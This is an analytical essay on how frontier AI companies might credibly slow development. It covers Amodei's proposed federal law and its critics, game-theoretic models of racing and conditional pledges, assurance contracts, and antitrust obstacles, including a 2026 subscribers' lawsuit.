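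In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had obeyed every AI rule.

Some critics think this is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI calls the waiting periods "too fast" and says that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligent AI outright. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, and that companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp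 of approval". Their objection applies most strongly to the powers to block risky models, which depend on somebody measuring the risk. It applies less to the waiting period, which an inspector can check from accurate, dated records, although someone must first decide which models count.

Others object to the regulator itself. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the big laboratories to write the rules and shut out smaller competitors. In August, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, had called an earlier plan for federal oversight a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted long delays and a win for China, according to Freedom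 Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Amodei's law would spare small companies because it applies only near the frontier, and it would require officials to follow clear procedures before blocking a model. But delays are a real possibility if the testers are short of staff.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic means it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have supported was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. As a test, he proposes that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Supporting a bill that could stop its own models would be a stronger signal than publishing an essay, but Anthropic would sacrifice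 less than if it stopped alone, since the bill would stop its rivals too.

### Why a common rule reduces doubt

A law that covers every competitor changes the race as well as the penalty. In the earlier payoff table with the strong temptation (T = 5), a firm holds back only if it faces an expected penalty of at least 2 − p, where p is its trust in its rival. If the law sets that penalty, x, at 1.5, a firm that is at least 50 percent sure of its rival holds back. If only one firm faced this penalty, under a pledge of its own, it would know that its rival still had every reason to race. Its p would be close to zero, and it would race too. When the law applies to both, each firm knows that the other faces the same 1.5, and p is likely to be much higher. (Both could still race if each expected the other to ignore the law.)

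Where the temptation is weaker (T = 3), even a small penalty helps. The trust a firm needs falls to (2 − x)/3, so a penalty of x = 0.5 lowers it from two-thirds to one-half. A firm also has less need to guess what its rival's leaders believe or who will succeed them, because the law applies to whoever is in charge. Firms that slow down because a statute requires it also face less antitrust risk than firms that privately agree to slow down.

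### Weak agencies, repeal and foreign rivals

All of this depends on x, which is small if the agency can't do its job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test every frontier model before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests overran a deadline. If the centre had the staff to finish four tests in time and companies submitted ten models, six would be released without a completed test. Companies could cause such a backlog by submitting their models together. The paper suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

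Legislators can also change their minds, like the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. If a law has a 15 percent chance of repeal each year, it has a 44 percent chance of lasting five years, and many pledges will fall due later than that. The state laws are already under threat. The draft package from which the FRONTIER Act came would override state rules on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that this would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The FRONTIER Act would impose its own duties, including published safety plans, incident reports and independent review, but it had not had a hearing by mid-September, and if Congress overrode the state laws without passing it, companies would have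 neither state nor federal duties of this kind.

Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, as *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, but Trump, who dismissed the September calls for a slowdown, remains president. A company that expects stricter rules soon has a reason to finish its riskiest work first.

An American law also leaves Chinese developers free to continue. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if only the United States paused, the danger might come from Chinese models instead, while China caught up and eventually moved ahead. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If a company trained two frontier models a year and waited 90 days each time, it would lose at most about six months of progress a year, enough to erase a six-month lead. The actual loss should be much smaller, because researchers could keep working with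 the older models during the wait. To protect the lead, Amodei would also restrict chip exports and crack down on *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model.

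## Conditional and joint pledges, and the limits of antitrust law

Until a law covers every competitor, a company that fears holding back alone can still make a conditional pledge, which takes effect only once its rivals have made the same one.

In the earlier payoff table, a firm that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Suppose two firms can sign a binding pledge that applies only if both sign. If the rival signs, a firm gets 4 by signing and 2 by refusing, because a refusal leaves both racing. If the rival refuses, the firm gets 2 either way. Signing therefore never leaves the firm worse off, so it no longer has to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. The same is true with the strong temptation (T = 5), because a firm can't get the 5 by refusing to sign.

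### Assurance contracts

An agreement that binds each signatory only once enough others have signed is an *assurance contract*. Crowdfunding websites use the same rule when they return everyone's money if a project misses its target. In 1989 the economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman studied a version in which people offer money towards something they will all share, such as a street lamp, and get it back if the total falls short. They found that people who know how much the lamp is worth to each of them should manage to pay for it whenever it is worth its cost. (The proof has to set aside some outcomes in which everybody offers too little because everybody else does.)

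With more than two firms, someone has to choose how many must sign before a pledge becomes binding. Bova and colleagues' version of the Windfall Clause requires every competitor to sign, but fewer may be enough. In a hypothetical case, four firms consider a pause that binds the signatories once three have signed. Each firm gets a payoff of 2 if all four race and 4 if all four pause. If three pause and one races, each pausing firm gets 3 and the racing firm gets 5.

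| Other firms that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 3 | 2 |
| Three | 4 | 5 |

This can settle with three firms signing while the fourth stays out and collects its 5, or with no firm signing, because one signature alone changes nothing.

Suppose a firm gives each of the others the same chance q of signing. Its own signature gains it 1 if exactly two others sign and loses it 1 if all three do, so on average signing is worth

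$$3q^2(1-q)-q^3=q^2(3-4q)$$

more than staying out. That is positive as long as q is below three-quarters, but it can be tiny. At q = 0.1 it is 0.026, and a modest legal bill would be enough to put the firm off.

In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy called a *dominant assurance contract*, in which the organiser promises to pay everyone who signed if too few others do. With a payment of 0.5, the value of signing at q = 0.1 rises from 0.026 to 0.51, so even a firm that expects the pledge to fail has a good reason to sign. If all the firms reason this way, the pledge succeeds and the organiser pays nothing. But the organiser must be able to pay, and 0.5 is a quarter of what each firm earns by racing. For companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic, probably only a government could offer that much. A smaller payment would be enough if signing cost almost nothing.

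Tabarrok's payment doesn't give the fourth firm a reason to sign, because once the other three have signed, it gets 5 by staying out and 4 by joining. Raising the threshold to four would, because if any firm then refuses, all four keep racing. But the higher threshold also lets any one firm block the agreement, including a firm whose leaders think the danger is imaginary.

### What the condition leaves unsolved

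An assurance contract gets firms to sign but does little to make them comply. If all four have signed, a firm that secretly keeps racing gets 5 instead of 4, a gain of 1. To deter this, the expected penalty d × L must be at least 1, the same as for an unconditional pledge. The other firms can resume racing in response, but only after they notice the breach.

A firm can also claim that the condition was never met. Suppose the other three firms have paused, and an auditor can confirm each pause 90 percent of the time. If the pledge requires all four to pause, the auditor will fail to confirm at least one of the others 27 percent of the time, which gives an unwilling firm a respectable excuse to carry on. If the pledge requires only three, counting the firm itself, two confirmations are enough, and the excuse is available only 3 percent of the time. A lower threshold therefore makes a pledge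 harder to escape after signing, but gives firms more reason not to sign.

### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models conditional pledges and penalties together. Two teams race through about 100 rounds of development for a large prize. In each round a team works either safely, which lowers its payoff, or unsafely, which does not and is one and a half times as fast in the main example. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

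With the paper's numbers, two safe teams earn an average of 51 a round each, and a safe team racing an unsafe one earns just 0.6. The other payoffs depend on the risk of disaster:

| Chance that unsafe work ends in disaster | Each of two unsafe teams earns | An unsafe team earns against a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.6 | 121.9 |
| 50% | 38.5 | 76.2 |
| 70% | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 15.2 |

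At 20 percent, both teams are better off taking the risk, which is the best result in the model. At 90 percent, teams learn to be safe without any help. From roughly 33 to 78 percent, both would do better by being safe but tend to end up unsafe. At 50 percent, a team is tempted to race even against a safe rival (76.2 against 51), like the firm with T = 5. At 70 percent, it would rather be safe if it could be sure its rival would be too, like the firm with T = 3.

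Han and colleagues then let teams commit to safety before they start. The commitment takes effect only if both teams accept it, and a team that refuses may work unsafely without punishment. In the simulation, 100 teams play in pairs and tend to copy whichever teams earn more.

The most successful strategy in much of the dangerous middle range is to offer the commitment, work safely if the other team accepts, punish it if it cheats, and race if it refuses. At a 50 percent risk, two teams that do this earn 51 each, minus a small deduction for committing. Against a team that refuses, they earn 38.5, the same as two refusers earn against each other. Conditional teams therefore lose almost nothing to refusers and do much better among themselves, so working safely spreads.

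Punishment slows the cheat down. A rival team that punishes a cheat also slows itself down. This works well if the punisher loses 0.3 of a unit of speed and the cheat loses 1, but some cheats survive if both lose a full unit, which is all the speed a safe team has. Honest teams are also tempted to leave the punishing to others. An outside institution such as the European Union avoids both problems because it is not in the race. Han and colleagues find similar results with either kind of punisher, though a weaker institutional penalty produces less safety in the middle range. They leave the institution's own costs to later work.

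The paper argues for voluntary commitments because if the peers or the institution punished all unsafe work, whether or not the team had made a promise, they would also suppress risks that are worth taking in the model. But in the model a disaster harms only the team that caused it. A risk that is worthwhile for two companies may be bad for everyone else, so the case against general regulation is much weaker than the case for letting firms bind themselves.

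The model also matches teams in pairs, where a team that refuses to commit always faces a racing opponent. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more players but leave the details to future work. The four-firm example suggests that the number of players matters a great deal, because a firm can refuse and still profit from the restraint of the other three. Teams in the model can also see a breach in the previous round, punish it at once and learn from many races, while real AI companies may get only one.

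### Conditional pledges in practice

OpenAI made an early pledge of this kind in its 2018 Charter, promising to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The Charter suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Such a promise could make a race much safer, since in the race model the leader cuts its precautions only because the team behind might overtake it. OpenAI would also have to act on the promise when it was losing, so it would give up less than a winner would under most danger pledges. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough and how likely the rival was to succeed, and OpenAI is not known to have ever invoked the promise.

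In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed *coordinated pausing*. Felstead (2026) summarises the scheme in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Versions of the proposal rely on public pressure, a formal agreement, one auditor shared by all the companies, or law.

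The scheme makes it cheaper for a firm to admit that its model failed a test. If a three-month pause would cost the firm $10 billion alone but $3 billion when its rivals pause too (invented figures), a much smaller penalty will deter it from hiding the failure. However, the rivals have to pause because of another firm's test result, and they will be tempted to argue that their models are not similar to the one that failed.

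Anthropic's offer of June 2026 is much looser. Felstead quotes the company as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer doesn't specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would adjudicate, although Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify all three.

The second step of Amodei's September plan, an agreement among companies in democratic countries, is more specific. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that companies might agree on checkpoints, where a model with a certain ability must pass specified alignment tests before anyone develops it further. They might also limit the computing used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. These terms are all still to be negotiated, and there is no minimum number of signatories.

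*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a pledge by individual researchers rather than companies. Signatories would stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier laboratory signed. The post leaves N and K open. Signatories could take leave, walk out or work only on safety. A website would check where they worked, hide their names until the pledge took effect, and publish a running count for each laboratory under a label such as "Org. A". Its author wanted comments on the idea and did not plan to run the scheme.

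Keeping the names secret is sensible because it lets researchers gather support without exposing themselves one at a time. The author admits there is no safe way to check a work email address without the employer finding out. Researchers on some American visas would have only 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

The threshold is the larger problem. The post lists seven laboratories, including two Chinese ones, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven will is only 21 percent. Without the two Chinese laboratories, it is 33 percent. One commenter also objected that progress may come to depend more on computing power than on people. The author replied that the laboratories still need their researchers, but accepted that the period in which a walkout would matter may be ending.

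### Why an agreement to slow may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning that they condemn the agreement without considering its justification. These include price-fixing and plain agreements to restrict output. An agreement among AI companies to release fewer models, or to release them later, could easily look like a restriction of output.

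Good motives may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. An association of American engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by tests, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from AI companies. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out while risking triple damages and further suits by the states.

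Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it doesn't cover a company that pauses on its own. Felstead points out that the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, are also evidence that an agreement exists. A shared auditor reduces the legal risk a little because each firm signs a contract only with the auditor, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work.

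Antitrust law weakens a joint pledge even after everyone has signed. American courts generally won't enforce an illegal agreement, so the penalties in the contract may be worthless. Antitrust liability also makes the pledge more expensive to keep. In the running example with d = 0.8, the expected loss from a breach is $12 billion and the gain is $10 billion, so the firm complies. If complying also exposes it to an expected $3 billion in damages and legal costs, the gain from leaving rises to $13 billion, which exceeds the expected loss.

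An "I will if you will" offer can create antitrust risk even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers. On a call with analysts, its executives had said the company would stop undercutting its only rival on price if the rival did the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. An AI developer's offer to slow down for safety if its rivals do too has the same form, though it is much more defensible.

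### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say the companies reduced the value of their subscriptions by agreeing to slow development. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them.

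According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

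The subscribers' case has two obvious weaknesses. First, several executives agreeing with an essay falls short of a deal, and Altman's reply named no speed, date or limit. Second, the subscribers must show that they lost something. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers would need similar evidence that better models would have existed without a deal.

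No court is known to have ruled yet on whether there was an agreement. SpaceXAI tried to split off from the case and arbitrate its part privately. The subscribers opposed this in late October, according to Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. The judge then refused to let SpaceXAI split off, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

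Even a weak lawsuit changes what companies will say. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint includes Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. A lawyer would much prefer Musk's "Dario is right" to a pledge with a date, a limit and a list of signatories, but a rival learns almost nothing from Musk's remark.

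Companies can also be sued for failing to slow down. In November, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, as Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports. A company could satisfy both sets of plaintiffs by stopping alone, but competition makes that especially hard.

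### Shared standards and shared speed limits

Joint safety work carries much less legal risk than a joint slowdown. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the effects of joint research projects instead of condemning them outright. Partners who notify the government in time owe a successful plaintiff only actual damages rather than triple damages. Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. The act mostly leaves out agreements that restrict the research each partner does separately, as a slowdown would.

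The wording of an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight distinguishes an agreement to jointly slow capability development from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The table roughly ranks the promises companies might make to each other.

| Joint promise | Antitrust risk | What it does for a doubtful rival |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about attacks and flaws | Low | Very little, because it doesn't limit anyone |
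| Run the same safety tests, on separate timetables | Fairly low | Shows whether precautions are similar |
| Hold back any model that fails a shared test | Higher | Slows a firm whose model is dangerous, if the test works |
| Cap training, or pause until an agreed date | Highest | Sets a limit that inspectors can measure |

The promises that most reassure a rival also carry the most antitrust risk. A cap on computing is fairly easy to verify, but it looks like an output restriction. A promise of "robust" safeguards is easier to defend in court but hard for anyone to verify. The White House Accord covers only controls and auditors and does not limit the pace of development.

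A strict enough standard can still slow everyone down. If every new model must pass three months of tests before release, the companies have agreed to a three-month delay. A company can shorten that delay by improving its testing, which is an advantage over a fixed pause because firms can keep competing on safety. The standard also lets large companies write tests that small ones can't afford.

### The argument over a waiver

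Fortune reports that Amodei asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had by October approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The narrower waiver would let rivals discuss a slowdown without necessarily letting them adopt one.

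Officials were unimpressed by the request for an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller takes a milder view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, saying companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

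The sceptics are probably right about joint tests and shared warnings. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks without much antitrust risk, and similar guidance for AI would be useful. But Kanter's argument does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, and Mondaq's article points out that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle it either.

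Federal guidance also can't stop a state attorney general or a group of subscribers from suing. Only Congress can grant a full exemption. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at certain thresholds, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. He opposes a general exemption for AI laboratories, which could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

Altman thinks OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption. He is right about embedded evaluators, published test results and OpenAI's own pauses in training, and a company that blamed antitrust law for not doing these things would be making an excuse. The law is a more plausible obstacle to a binding cap shared with Anthropic and Google, or to a promise to pay them if OpenAI exceeds it.

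### Firms outside the pact

Even a lawful pact doesn't bind a developer that refuses to sign it. Suppose the signatories are six months ahead of such a developer and slow to half speed while it keeps its old pace. It gains half a month on them every month and catches up in a year. If they slow only to 80 percent, it needs two and a half years. (An outsider that makes progress partly by copying the leaders' models would slow down as well.) The signatories could agree in advance that the pact lapses when their lead falls to three months, which at half speed would take six months. The escape clause would then depend on a measured gap instead of each company's opinion of its rivals, but someone would have to measure it.

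Chinese developers are the most important outsiders, and Amodei's second step deliberately leaves them out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper has its own interests, but a pact that openly aims to preserve an American lead gives Chinese companies little reason to help.

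*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, another LessWrong post, is more hopeful. It argues that a few weeks' delay may harm a Chinese laboratory less than the leading American one, particularly if the agreement leaves room to catch up. The post compares this with the SALT arms talks, in which it says the Soviet Union preferred a freeze that kept a small American advantage to a race it might lose badly. The comparison is loose, because the 1972 agreement also let the Soviet Union keep more land-based missiles than the United States, and a country that is behind may want something in return for staying behind.

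A developer that would lose little by signing may still do better by staying out. In the four-firm example, a Chinese developer that expects the Americans to slow down anyway gets 4 if it signs and 5 if it stays out, so it will stay out. If the pact can't begin without its signature, it gets 4 if it signs and 2 if it refuses, so it should sign. For this to work, the Americans would have to be ready to keep racing if it refused.
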